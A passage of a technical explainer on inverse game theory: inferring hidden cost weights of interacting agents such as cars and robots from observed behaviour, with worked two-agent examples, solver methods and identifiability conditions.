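# Inferring the Hidden Objectives of Interacting Agents from Their Behaviour and Context

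## Agents whose objectives are hidden

When several agents act in the same space, each has aims that the others cannot inspect. Inverse game theory studies how to infer those aims from behaviour, assuming that the agents respond to one another. It draws on tools from control engineering, economics and machine learning, and much recent work concerns robots and cars in traffic.

A robot car arrives at an intersection as a human driver approaches from the other side. The driver may go straight or turn left across the robot's path. The robot can measure the other car's position and heading, and a camera may pick up a turn signal, but it cannot measure where the driver means to go, and it has only a split second to decide. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as its main test. The problem is hardest early, when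 the other car has just entered the intersection and has not yet committed to a turn. An estimator that returns one best-fitting destination may then settle on "straight" with full confidence, whereas an experienced human driver would hold back in case of an aggressive left turn.

An older approach to such scenes is to predict what the other car will do and then plan around the prediction. But the other driver reacts to the robot, so the right prediction depends on the robot's plan. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, simulated a car merging from a ramp onto a busy road. With three cars in the scene, a planner that assumed the other cars would keep a constant velocity had 28 collisions in 100 trials. A planner that inferred the others' preferred speeds and lanes, and treated the merge as a game, had none. The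 simulated drivers were also solving a game, which favours any planner built the same way. But a game-based planner needs an objective for every agent, and *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) warns that controllers which treat the others' objectives as perfectly known can become unsafe once those agents depart from the expected behaviour.

### What a game is made of

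An *agent* is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a driver, a robot or a firm setting prices. The *ego agent* is the one doing the inference. Any other agent is called "the other agent" here, though many papers call it the opponent even when there is no hostility. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, such as the position, speed and heading of every car. An *action*, which control engineers call a control input, is what one agent does in one time step, such as applying a certain acceleration and steering angle. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and every agent's action.

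Each agent also has a *cost function*, which assigns a number to every way the interaction could go, with lower numbers being better. In Jain and colleagues' intersection example, the cost adds up three terms over the planning period: the squared distance to the agent's goal, 0.1 times the squared size of its control input, and, when the two cars are closer than a minimum distance, 400 times the cube of the shortfall. The numbers 0.1 and 400 are *cost weights*, which set how much effort and near misses count relative to distance from the goal.

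The symbol θ stands for the *game parameters*, the unknown numbers in the model, which are most often the weights or goals in the other agents' cost functions. In the intersection example, θ is the two coordinates of the point the other driver is heading for. In Liu and colleagues' merging example, it contains a preferred speed and a target lane for each of the other drivers. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) models a highway with five cars and also estimates how strongly each driver prefers to keep clear of the others.

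Some limits are constraints rather than terms in the cost function. A private constraint, such as a top speed, restricts one agent whatever the others do. A *shared constraint* binds several agents at once, so the moves open to one agent depend on the moves the others make. The usual example is that no two cars may touch.

What should an observer expect such agents to do? The usual answer is a *Nash equilibrium*: a set of plans, one for each agent, in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own plan. If τⁱ is agent i's plan, τ⁻ⁱ stands for everyone else's plans, and Jⁱ is agent i's cost, then the starred plans form an equilibrium when

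Jⁱ(τⁱ*, τ⁻ⁱ*) ≤ Jⁱ(τⁱ, τ⁻ⁱ*)

for every agent i and every alternative plan τⁱ it could have followed. Finding such plans exactly is very hard in general, so the programs that robots run settle for local equilibria, in which no small change of plan helps anybody.

An agent's plan can take two forms. With an *open-loop strategy*, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions at the start, based only on the initial state. A *feedback strategy* is a rule that gives an action for whatever state comes up. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) constructs small games in which the two kinds of strategy lead to visibly different motion even though the agents' objectives are the same. In one game, two agents move on a plane. Agent 1 tries to keep agent 2 close to the origin, agent 2 tries to stay close to agent 1, and each tries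 to limit its own effort. If both use open-loop strategies, agent 1 treats agent 2's moves as fixed, so it cannot influence them and its best plan is to stand still. If both use feedback strategies, agent 2's rule is to chase agent 1, and agent 1 can use that rule to draw agent 2 towards the origin.

An observer who assumes the wrong kind of strategy may infer the wrong cost functions. Most robotics work still assumes open-loop strategies, mainly because feedback equilibria take a lot of computation. Peters and colleagues argue that open-loop plans capture the interaction between agents as long as everyone replans often, but they recommend that later work try the alternatives.

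### Running the game backwards

Solving the *forward game* means finding the equilibrium when every agent's objective is known. Solving the *inverse game* means finding which objectives would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium.

The ego agent can draw on two kinds of evidence, the interaction history and the context. The *interaction history* is the recent observed states or actions of all agents, usually limited to a fixed window so that the computation does not grow over time. Liu and colleagues' simulations use ten steps of 0.1 seconds, and Jain and colleagues' trajectory-only experiments use fifteen steps. *Context* is everything else the ego agent can observe, such as a road map, a camera image or a market signal. The oncoming car's turn signal is context, and it may be nearly the only evidence available when the car has just come into view. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework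 for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of evidence, with a neural network that takes in the agents' past trajectories and the map and outputs the agents' cost weights.

Three terms from statistics describe how evidence bears on θ. The *likelihood*, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observations y if θ were the true value. The usual way to compute it is to solve the forward game with that θ and treat the gap between the resulting trajectory and the observed one as Gaussian sensor noise. The θ with the highest likelihood is then the one whose equilibrium trajectory is closest to the data, measured by the sum of squared gaps over all time steps, with noisier measurements given less weight. The *prior*, p(θ), is the probability the ego agent gives to each value of θ before it sees any behaviour. The *posterior*, p(θ | y), is the probability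 it gives afterwards, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

Suppose one in five drivers turns left at this intersection, and drivers about to turn left are four times as likely to brake early as other drivers. Seeing a driver brake early then raises the probability of a left turn from 20% to 50%. An estimator that uses only the likelihood would predict a left turn, because early braking is more likely before a left turn than otherwise.

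All this has to happen while the cars are moving, and that is where *receding-horizon planning* comes in. The ego agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again with new observations. Put together with the inverse game, this gives a loop, which Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora set out as an algorithm:

1. Observe the other agents and add the new readings to the window, dropping the oldest.
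2. Update the estimate of θ so that the game's equilibrium fits the window better, starting from the previous estimate.
3. Solve the forward game with the updated θ.
4. Carry out the first action of the ego agent's part of the solution, then return to the first step.

The equilibrium contains both a prediction of what the other agents will do and the ego agent's best response to that prediction, so there is no separate forecasting stage whose predictions could become outdated. The computation took 0.035 seconds on average on a wheeled robot that followed either another robot or a walking person without knowing their goal in advance.

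The other agents may well be replanning too. If so, the window contains only the first step of each of their successive plans. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) treats such data as fundamentally different from one complete optimal trajectory, even with a single agent.

### Two agents on a line

A game small enough to solve by hand shows why the interaction matters to the inference. There is no time and no noise. Two agents each pick a point on a line, agent 1 choosing x₁ and agent 2 choosing x₂. Agent 1 has a goal g₁ and would also like to be near agent 2, so it minimises

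(x₁ − g₁)² + (x₁ − x₂)².

Agent 2 has its own goal g₂, and a weight w₂ on being near agent 1. It minimises

(x₂ − g₂)² + w₂(x₂ − x₁)².

Agent 1 is the ego agent. It has its own cost function and can observe x₂, but g₂ and w₂ are hidden from it, so θ = (g₂, w₂).

To find the equilibrium, take each agent's cost, differentiate it with respect to that agent's own choice, and set the result to zero. For agent 1 this gives x₁ = (g₁ + x₂)/2, the midpoint between its goal and the other agent. For agent 2 it gives x₂ = (g₂ + w₂x₁)/(1 + w₂), a weighted average of the same kind. Both conditions hold at an equilibrium, so the expression for x₁ can go into the one for x₂:

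(1 + w₂)x₂ = g₂ + w₂(g₁ + x₂)/2.

Collecting the terms in x₂ and multiplying by two leaves (2 + w₂)x₂ = 2g₂ + w₂g₁, and so

x₂ = (2g₂ + w₂g₁)/(2 + w₂).

With g₁ = 0, g₂ = 3 and w₂ = 1, the equilibrium is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Each agent is one unit from its goal and one unit from the other agent, so each has a cost of 2. Both costs would fall to 1.8 at x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 1.8, but either agent could then lower its own cost further by moving back towards its goal, so this is not an equilibrium. The Nash condition describes agents that cannot commit to a joint plan, which is roughly the situation of strangers in traffic.

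Now run it backwards. An observer sees agent 2 stop at 2. If that observer ignores the interaction and assumes that agent 2 simply went where it wanted to go, the inferred goal is 2. The true goal is 3. No measurement error is involved, and watching the same scene a thousand times would not help, because the mistake lies in the model. An observer who takes the interaction into account, and who happens to know that w₂ = 1, turns the formula round and gets g₂ = (3 × 2 − 1 × 0)/2 = 3. (Without w₂, this one scene does not settle both hidden numbers, since many weights can explain the same behaviour.)

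The misreading does no harm until the situation changes, because agent 2 will still be at 2, as predicted. Suppose agent 1's goal moves from 0 to 3. The formula now puts agent 2 at (6 + 3)/3 = 3, and agent 1 at 3 as well. An observer who inferred a goal of 2 still expects agent 2 at 2. If that observer is agent 1, it will go to 2.5, halfway between its new goal and the position where it wrongly expects agent 2.

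### Where the question came from

Researchers were inferring objectives from behaviour long before anyone did so for games. Peters and colleagues trace *inverse optimal control*, the recovery of a cost function from observed control decisions, to a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman. In the same decade, engineers studying how people operate machines by hand tried assuming that the operator's control was already optimal and computing what it was optimal for. Machine learning researchers took up the problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it as extracting a reward function (a cost function with the sign reversed) from observed optimal behaviour, and characterised all the reward functions for which a given way of acting is optimal.

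These methods assume a single decision-maker whose environment does not respond strategically. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, argued that this is inadequate when agents respond to each other. In a game, the reward for an action depends on what the other agents do, so an agent cannot just pick the action with the best reward, and an observer cannot test its behaviour for optimality alone. They replaced optimality with regret, the average amount an agent would have gained by swapping one of its actions for another while the others behaved as before. Because the observer does not know the agents' hidden preference weights, they required the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible setting of those weights. Among the predictions that meet this condition, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which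 assumes the least beyond it. They called the task the inverse equilibrium problem.

Economists had worked on related problems for decades. In revealed preference theory, they study what a buyer's purchases imply about the buyer's tastes, and econometricians use sales data to estimate consumers' preferences and firms' production costs. The buyer's problem can be written as a set of linear inequalities that tightens as more purchases are observed. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) used the same form for games and studied how much computation it takes to infer the players' valuations. In their motivating example, drivers commute over the same road network every day, with some roads closed on some days, and an observer must find valuations that explain the traffic on all the days.

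In equilibrium, no player gains by switching from one action to another. Once an observer knows the players' behaviour, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities. A linear program can therefore find utilities that fit the behaviour in polynomial time, if the utilities depend on few parameters and the structure of the game is known. This is easier than computing a Nash equilibrium from known utilities, which is intractable even with two players. If the observer must also infer the structure, such as which players affect which, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

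Researchers are still working on this question. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) ask how many observed actions an observer needs to recover the whole set of payoffs that fit, instead of picking one. Kuleshov and Schrijvers avoid the problem of limited observations because their algorithm assumes the complete equilibrium is known exactly. The robot at the intersection has only about a second of noisy position data from an interaction that is still under way.

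## Fitting the weights by solving the game repeatedly

The simplest result an observer can compute from such data is a *point estimate*, a single best guess for θ with no measure of its uncertainty. Most methods for computing one start from the condition used to solve the two-agent example, that the derivative of each agent's cost with respect to its own choice is zero. An inverse method substitutes the observed plans into this condition and searches for the weights.

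In a game that unfolds over time, agents cannot choose their positions freely, because the dynamics link each state to the previous one. The standard method adds an unknown for each of these constraints, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, which measures how much the agent's cost would change if the constraint were relaxed slightly. Setting the derivatives to zero with the multipliers included gives the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

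### Measuring how far behaviour is from optimal

Suppose an observer has recorded every agent's states and actions exactly. The only unknowns left in the KKT conditions are the weights and the multipliers. If each cost is a weighted sum of known terms, both kinds of unknown appear linearly, so the inverse game shrinks to a system of linear equations, as Peters and colleagues show, and each agent's equations stand apart from the others'. In the two-agent example there is one equation for agent 2:

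(x₂ − g₂) + w₂(x₂ − x₁) = 0.

With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and w₂ = 1, it gives g₂ = 3 without solving the game.

Real recordings rarely satisfy the equations for any weights, so researchers minimise the *residual*, the sum of the squared amounts by which the data violate them. With costs of this form the problem is convex, so every local minimum is global. Setting all the weights to zero would make every trajectory optimal, so researchers commonly rule this out by requiring the weights to be positive and add up to one.

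Karg, Varga and Hohmann (2024) call this approach indirect in *Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games*. A direct method guesses a cost function, solves the game for it, and compares the resulting trajectories with the observed ones. Solving a game for every guess makes the method slow and poorly suited to large problems. The indirect approach needs little enough computation to run while the agents are still moving. Zhang, Li and Yu (2021) process the states and actions recursively as they arrive in *Online Inverse Identification of Noncooperative Dynamic Games*.

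Karg and colleagues do something similar for feedback strategies. They first fit each player's strategy directly to its recorded actions, then put the fitted strategies into the equations that define a feedback equilibrium. This makes each player's equations independent of the others', so a small quadratic optimisation for each player yields the cost parameters. Their offline version finds the whole set of parameters that would produce the observed trajectories, and their online version provably converges to a member of that set. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) extends the use of quadratic programs to games with constraints, recovering the multipliers along with the weights.

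*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) measures the violation by regret instead of derivatives. It sets up a contest between two sides. One picks the parameters to make the players' total gain from deviating as small as possible, and the other picks, for each player, the change of strategy that would have gained the most under those parameters. If regret is convex in the parameters, standard methods find the answer in polynomial time. Unlike the KKT conditions, this criterion also rules out large changes of strategy that would benefit a player. An extension for imperfect records predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a widely used statistical forecasting method.

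Minimising residuals can require data that the observer does not have. A camera gives a car's position and perhaps its heading, but not its acceleration or steering angle, so the observer must reconstruct these from noisy positions and then treat them as exact. Minimising residuals can also waste information, as the two-agent example shows. Suppose an observer knows that g₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and measures both positions with independent errors of standard deviation σ. Agent 2's equation gives g₂ = 2x₂ − x₁, an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of about 2.2σ. But agent 1 is also at its best position, halfway between 0 and agent 2, so x₁ must be half of x₂. Using this as well gives g₂ = 0.6x₁ + 1.2x₂ and reduces the error to about 1.3σ. Agent 1 reacts to agent 2, so its position carries information about agent 2's goal. Minimising the residual ignores that information, because g₂ does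 not appear in agent 1's equation.

### Fitting noisy data under equilibrium conditions

Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, treat the true trajectory as one more unknown. They look for the weights, states and actions that

maximise p(y | x, u), subject to (x, u) being an equilibrium of the game with weights θ.

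Here x is all the states, u is all the actions and y is the observations. In practice, the KKT conditions replace the equilibrium requirement. The observer no longer has to measure speeds or actions, because the conditions relate them to the positions it can see.

The problem is no longer convex, because the conditions now contain products of an unknown weight and an unknown state, even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. An optimiser may stop at a poor solution if it starts from a bad initial guess, so the team starts it from a trajectory smoothed without regard to the game.

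In later tests, Peters and colleagues simulated two cars whose paths to their goals conflict. They compared their constrained method with residual minimisation on smoothed data, using 40 recordings at each of 22 noise levels. Both methods recovered the weights when there was no noise. With noise, the residual method sometimes returned weights so ill-conditioned that the forward game could no longer be solved. This happened 104 times out of 880 with full state measurements and 218 times when the cars' speeds were hidden, but never with the constrained method. The simulated drivers played exactly the kind of game that both methods assume, so the comparison covers only the effects of noise and missing measurements.

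The constrained method also works better when an interaction is still under way. In one of the simulations, a car swerves left early to avoid a near miss much later, but the observer sees only the first 10 of 25 time steps. Residual minimisation treats the game as if it ended at step 10, when the cars are still far apart, so it can explain the swerve only by an extreme dislike of being near other cars. It then predicts that the two cars will race away from each other. The constrained method estimates the trajectory beyond the last observation, so it can explain the swerve by a modest dislike of proximity that matters later. Across the whole test, the constrained method predicted better from 5 observed steps than residual minimisation did from 15, though it took longer to compute.

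Peters and colleagues left out inequality constraints, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance between cars. Adding them to an already nonconvex optimisation makes it much harder, and few tools can solve the resulting problem.

### Differentiating the equilibrium

Liu and colleagues remove the equilibrium constraints from the optimisation and fit θ by ordinary gradient descent. At each step, they use a game solver to compute the equilibrium for the current θ, compare it with the observations, and adjust θ to reduce the difference. This requires a *differentiable game solver*, which can also compute how the equilibrium would shift if θ changed slightly.

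It begins with the conditions that every agent must meet. Write hⁱ = 0 for agent i's dynamics and starting state, pⁱ ≥ 0 for its private limits, and s ≥ 0 for the constraints that all agents share. Each gets multipliers, and agent i's cost with all of them attached is its Lagrangian:

Lⁱ = Jⁱ + μⁱ·hⁱ − λⁱ·pⁱ − λˢ·s.

The stacked conditions are then, for all agents together,

- ∇Lⁱ = 0, where the derivative is with respect to agent i's own states and actions
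- hⁱ = 0
- 0 ≤ pⁱ ⊥ λⁱ ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ s ⊥ λˢ ≥ 0.

The symbol ⊥ means that at least one number in each pair is zero. For example, if a car is below its speed limit, the limit has no effect on its choices and the multiplier is zero. Liu and colleagues give all the agents the same λˢ, which amounts to assuming that they are equally responsible for avoiding a collision.

Conditions of this kind form a *mixed complementarity problem*. Collect all the unknowns, meaning states, actions and multipliers, in one long list z, and pair each entry zⱼ with one function Fⱼ and one lower bound ℓⱼ. The bound is zero for multipliers of inequality constraints and minus infinity for everything else. A solution is a list z in which, for every j,

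either zⱼ > ℓⱼ and Fⱼ(z; θ) = 0, or zⱼ = ℓⱼ and Fⱼ(z; θ) ≥ 0.

(The general definition also allows upper bounds, but these games do not need them.) Off-the-shelf programs solve such problems, finding all the agents' plans at once.

Now change θ by a tiny amount. Where a limit has slack, its multiplier is zero and will stay at zero, so its derivative is zero and it drops out. The remaining entries z̄ satisfy F̄(z̄, θ) = 0 before the change and must satisfy it afterwards. Differentiating both sides gives a linear system for the derivative of the equilibrium:

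(∂F̄/∂z̄)(dz̄/dθ) = −∂F̄/∂θ.

This is the *implicit function theorem*. The number of iterations the solver took to reach the equilibrium does not matter, because the system involves only the equilibrium.

In the two-agent example with w₂ = 1, and with a common factor of two removed, the stacked conditions are

2x₁ − x₂ − g₁ = 0 and 2x₂ − x₁ − g₂ = 0.

Let a and b be the derivatives of x₁ and x₂ with respect to g₂. The linear system is 2a − b = 0 and 2b − a = 1, so a = 1/3 and b = 2/3. If agent 2's goal moves one unit, agent 2 moves two thirds of a unit and agent 1 follows by one third. If agent 1 had stayed where it was, agent 2 would have moved only half a unit.

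That number is all that gradient descent needs. The observer sees agent 2 at 2, starts from the guess g₂ = 0, and measures the misfit as (x₂ − 2)², where x₂ is the predicted position. By the chain rule the gradient is 2(x₂ − 2) × 2/3. With a step size of 0.5, the first steps are:

| Guess for g₂ | Predicted x₂ | Gradient | Next guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.33 | 0.89 | −1.48 | 2.07 |
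| 2.07 | 1.38 | −0.82 | 2.49 |

Each step reduces the error to five ninths of its previous size, and after ten steps the guess is within 0.01 of the true goal, 3. A step size of 9/8 would have reached 3 in one step, and any step size above 9/4 would have made the guesses diverge, but in a real game the observer does not know these values in advance. Each row of the table also requires solving the forward game again.

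### Where the derivative fails

The linear system has no unique solution if its matrix is singular. For example, if two agents care only about being close to each other, both conditions reduce to x₁ = x₂. Every shared position is then an equilibrium, so where the equilibrium moves when something changes is not uniquely determined. Liu and colleagues compute the least-squares solution instead of inverting the matrix. This solution always exists, but when the matrix is singular it is a usable direction and not a true derivative.

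A constraint that is only just active causes a different problem. In the two-agent example, still with w₂ = 1 and g₁ = 0, suppose agent 2 must stay at least one unit above agent 1 and both agents share the multiplier. For g₂ below 3 the constraint binds, and the equilibrium is x₂ = (g₂ + 1)/2, which rises by half a unit for each unit of g₂. For g₂ above 3 the agents are already more than one unit apart, and the slope is two thirds, as before. At exactly 3 the gap is one unit, the multiplier is zero and the curve has a kink. The program has to treat the constraint as either active or inactive there, which gives it the slope on one side or the other. Both slopes are positive in this example, so the descent would still go in the right direction. Fridovich-Keil (2026) notes in *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl* that this limitation comes from the KKT conditions themselves, so a better solver would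 not remove it. Liu and colleagues found neither a singular system nor a just-active constraint in 100 simulations of a two-robot tracking game.

A constraint that is firmly active can stop the descent altogether. Suppose that a wall keeps agent 2 from going beyond 1.5, that the observer sees it at 1.2, and that the first guess for its goal is 4. The predicted position is then 1.5, against the wall. A slightly smaller goal would leave agent 2 against the wall too, so the gradient is zero and the guess stays at 4, although the prediction is wrong. The true goal is 1.8. The observer has to notice the remaining misfit and start again from somewhere else. (Likelihoods can be flat without any wall, too, when different weights lead to the same behaviour.)

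### Merging from a ramp

Liu and colleagues tested the method in the merging scenario, with 3, 5 or 7 cars packed into a short stretch of road. The ego car could observe only positions and headings. The game included limits on speed, steering and acceleration, a traffic light, and a ban on collisions. The program ran at most 30 gradient steps per time step. The team compared the method with the 2021 constrained-likelihood method, which had to leave out the inequality constraints when estimating the weights but respected them when planning. They ran 100 trials for each number of cars.

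| Cars | Method | Collisions | Parameter error | Trajectory error (m) | Computation time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Differentiable solver | 0 | 0.41 | 1.29 | 0.081 |
| 3 | Constrained likelihood | 0 | 2.39 | 1.32 | 0.060 |
| 5 | Differentiable solver | 0 | 0.47 | 1.66 | 0.29 |
| 5 | Constrained likelihood | 1 | 2.15 | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| 7 | Differentiable solver | 1 | 0.46 | 1.89 | 0.68 |
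| 7 | Constrained likelihood | 7 | 1.93 | 2.01 | 0.63 |

The differentiable solver's parameter errors are four to six times smaller, yet its predicted trajectories are barely better. Over a short horizon in dense traffic, different preferences can lead to nearly the same motion. The two methods did about equally well on the ego car's own cost, and neither did significantly worse than a planner given the other drivers' true objectives. The clear difference is in safety with seven cars, where the constraints matter most. A third planner solved the same game with each driver's objective set to keeping its initial speed and lane. Its trajectory errors were about 8 metres, and it collided 8 times in the seven-car scenario, so most of the gain in prediction comes from inferring the objectives at all.

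Only the three-car case ran fast enough to keep up with the simulation, which advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues report that the estimate needed on average 11 gradient steps with three cars, 19 with five and 23 with seven. Dividing the total times by these counts gives roughly 7, 15 and 30 milliseconds per gradient step. Adding cars therefore makes each step slower, because the game to solve is larger, and also increases the number of steps. The gradient steps cannot run in parallel, since each one starts from the result of the one before.

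Researchers therefore turned to learned inference. A neural network can do the slow search during training, and afterwards a single pass through it takes about the same time however hard the case is. Liu and colleagues used a network to supply the first guess, and others have since used one to produce the weights directly.

### Feedback strategies

Both the constrained-likelihood method and the differentiable solver assume that agents commit to a sequence of actions. If they follow feedback strategies instead, the optimality conditions at each time step contain the solution of the game from the next step onwards, which makes them hard to write down and harder to differentiate. For a given θ, Li and colleagues approximate the game around its current solution with one that has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, whose feedback equilibrium is easy to compute. They repeat this until the solution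 settles. To get the gradient, they hold the final approximation fixed and compute only how its equilibrium depends on the weights. This omits part of the true derivative, because the approximation itself changes with θ.

They tested the method on two simulated cars, with the leader trying to guide the follower into a particular lane. The observer could not measure speeds and saw nothing from step 11 to step 19 of 40. On average, the misfit fell at every iteration, so the approximate gradient was good enough for descent. The weights it found also predicted the cars' motion from new starting positions better than weights fitted with the open-loop method of Peters and colleagues. Because the simulated cars followed feedback strategies, the result shows how much accuracy is lost by assuming open-loop play when drivers behave that way, but it leaves open whether real drivers do.

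### Faster solvers since

Every gradient step requires solving a forward game, so a faster game solver speeds up the whole method. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) describes PATH, a solver from 1995, as the de facto standard for mixed complementarity problems, though PATH was not designed for real-time use.

Fridovich-Keil's open-source replacement was much faster than PATH on a lane-change game with two cars and ten time steps. It averaged 0.9 milliseconds per game against PATH's 45, and it solved all 1,024 test games, while PATH failed on 28. Computing the derivative adds little time, because the program has already factorised the matrix in the linear system during its last iteration. At that speed, twenty gradient steps on a two-car game would take about 20 milliseconds. The program can also solve many versions of a game at once. It solved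 all 1,024 in 0.44 seconds on an ordinary multi-core processor, about a hundred times faster than PATH solving them one by one. An observer could therefore start the descent from many guesses at once, which guards against stalling and adds little computing time. The gains shrink as the plans get longer, with the share of games solved falling to 92% at 30 time steps and 57% at 50. Fridovich-Keil has not yet tried the solver inside a robot's planning loop.

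Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aerial GRIPPER*, run a fast inverse game on a real drone, which uses a four-fingered gripper to try to catch a target that evades it while heading for a goal. The drone infers how the target weighs saving energy, keeping to its path and escaping. The team criticises earlier methods for the computation they spend inverting large matrices to get the gradient. A descent step needs only the product of the matrix of derivatives and the vector of gaps between prediction and observation. An iterative method can find that product through repeated matrix-vector multiplication, without inverting a matrix. The drone updates its estimate and plan more than 50 times a second, and in real-world tests it caught its target and delivered it. However, the game has only two agents.

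Fast solvers can also return points that are not equilibria, because they usually stop once the KKT conditions hold. If agent 2 in the running example has a weight of w₂ = −1.5, it wants to keep away from agent 1. With g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 3, the conditions hold at x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 12, but agent 2's cost is at a maximum there, so it would do better to move in either direction. An inverse method that trusted this point would compare the observations with behaviour that agent 2 would not choose. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) checks for this by counting the positive and negative eigenvalues of each agent's KKT matrix, and alters the solver's steps to push it away from many such points. In merging games, with up to ten random restarts, the solver found a certified local equilibrium in every case with two to seven cars and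 in 98% of cases with eight. Planning for a race between four miniature cars typically took under 130 milliseconds, with every car's objective known.

An inverse game would need several such solutions for each update. In a companion paper, *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026), Zhang and Tsiotras still describe solution speed as a bottleneck and controlling more than about four agents in a fast-moving task as an unsolved problem. Tools for slower or smaller problems are already readily available. For example, *NashOpt* (2025), an open-source Python library, computes equilibria with private and shared constraints and also handles inverse games.

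## When behaviour determines the weights and when it does not

A game solver can return weights that reproduce the observed motion exactly and are still wrong, because other weights would have reproduced it just as well. Parameters are *identifiable* if the available observations would determine them uniquely without noise. If they are not identifiable, the observer needs a different kind of observation or an assumption that narrows the possible weights, because a faster solver or a more precise sensor will not help.

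### Why different weights can produce the same behaviour

Behaviour can fail to determine the weights for four reasons, one of which is scale. An agent's cost function affects its behaviour only through how it ranks the agent's options, and multiplying the whole function by ten does not change the ranking. In the two-agent example, agent 2 minimises (x₂ − g₂)² + w₂(x₂ − x₁)², where the first term has a weight of 1. If that weight were v instead, agent 2's behaviour would depend only on the ratio w₂/v. The observer can also rescale each agent's cost separately without changing the predicted behaviour. The observer can therefore infer how an agent trades one of its aims against another, but not whether one agent cares more than another about avoiding a collision.

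Trivial cost functions are another source of ambiguity. The all-zero cost function makes every trajectory optimal. Similarly, Barbara and colleagues point out that in two-player matrix games, where each player picks an action from a list and a table gives the payoffs, a table full of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium. Fixing one weight at 1 rules out the all-zero cost function but can still allow other trivial ones. Suppose agent 1 stops at 1 and agent 2 at 2, and the observer tries g₂ = 1 and w₂ = −1. Agent 2's cost is then (x₂ − 1)² − (x₂ − 1)², which is zero for every x₂, so every stopping point is optimal, including 2. Requiring the weights to be positive excludes this case.

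Different combinations of weights can also explain the same behaviour. A driver who hangs back may prefer a low speed, or may dislike being close to the car in front. Finally, a weight may have no effect in a given situation. In the intersection game of Jain and colleagues, if the cars never come closer than the minimum distance, the same paths satisfy the equilibrium conditions whether the weight on proximity is 4 or 40,000.

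### Agents that look the same until the situation changes

In the two-agent example with g₁ = 0, agent 2 stops at x₂ = 2g₂/(2 + w₂). An observer who sees it stop at 2 can conclude only that g₂ = 2 + w₂. Agent 2 may have a goal of 2 and no interest in agent 1 (w₂ = 0), a goal of 3 and a weight of 1, or a goal of 4 and a weight of 2. Agent 1's position does not help, because agent 1 always stops halfway between 0 and agent 2. Watching the same scene repeatedly with perfect sensors would not rule out any of these combinations.

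The picture changes when agent 1 has a different goal:

| Goal g₂ | Weight w₂ | x₂ when g₁ = 0 | x₂ when g₁ = 3 | x₂ when g₁ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

The pair (2, 0) fits the first scene perfectly, but if agent 2 has one of the other pairs, an observer who settled on (2, 0) will be wrong by 2 or 3 units in the last scene. Because pairs that fit the old data equally well can give different predictions for a new scene, observing that scene can help to tell them apart. If agent 2 stops at 2 when g₁ = 0 and at 4 when g₁ = 6, the two equations have only one solution, g₂ = 3 and w₂ = 1.

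Some scenes determine an agent's goal exactly but give no information about its weight. For example, when g₁ = 3, an agent 2 with a goal of 3 stops at 3 whatever its weight, because both agents end up on the same spot and neither pulls the other away from it. Observing the scene at g₁ = 0 as well is enough to recover both the goal and the weight.

The situations must also differ enough for the observer to estimate the weights despite measurement error. Agent 2's position rises linearly with g₁, with slope w₂/(2 + w₂), so the observer can estimate w₂ from the slope. Suppose each measurement of x₂ has an error with standard deviation 0.1. If g₁ moves from 0 to 6, the slope has a standard error of about 0.02, which puts w₂ between roughly 0.9 and 1.1. If g₁ moves only from 0 to 0.3, the standard error is about 0.47. A nonnegative weight can produce any slope from 0 to 1, so the observer learns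 almost nothing about w₂. The weights are identifiable in both cases because identifiability assumes noiseless data.

### From data to strategies, and from strategies to weights

Most exact results concern linear-quadratic games, in which the dynamics are linear and each agent's cost is quadratic in the states and actions. At a feedback equilibrium of such a game, each agent's action is the current state multiplied by a table of numbers called the agent's gains. Inference can then proceed in two steps, as in the method of Karg and colleagues, and either step can fail on its own.

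The observer first has to recover the gains. A car that always stays exactly in the centre of its lane gives no evidence about how it would correct an error, so the recorded states have to vary. Control engineers call this requirement *persistence of excitation*. In *Inverse Linear–Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, Günther, Thömmes and colleagues (2025) assume several recordings of the same game, whose states at every moment together span the state space. Under that condition, an ordinary least-squares regression of actions on states gives each agent's gains exactly, even though random disturbances affect the system.

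The second step goes from gains to weights. With the gains known, the equilibrium conditions become linear in the weights, and the observer can write them for each agent i as

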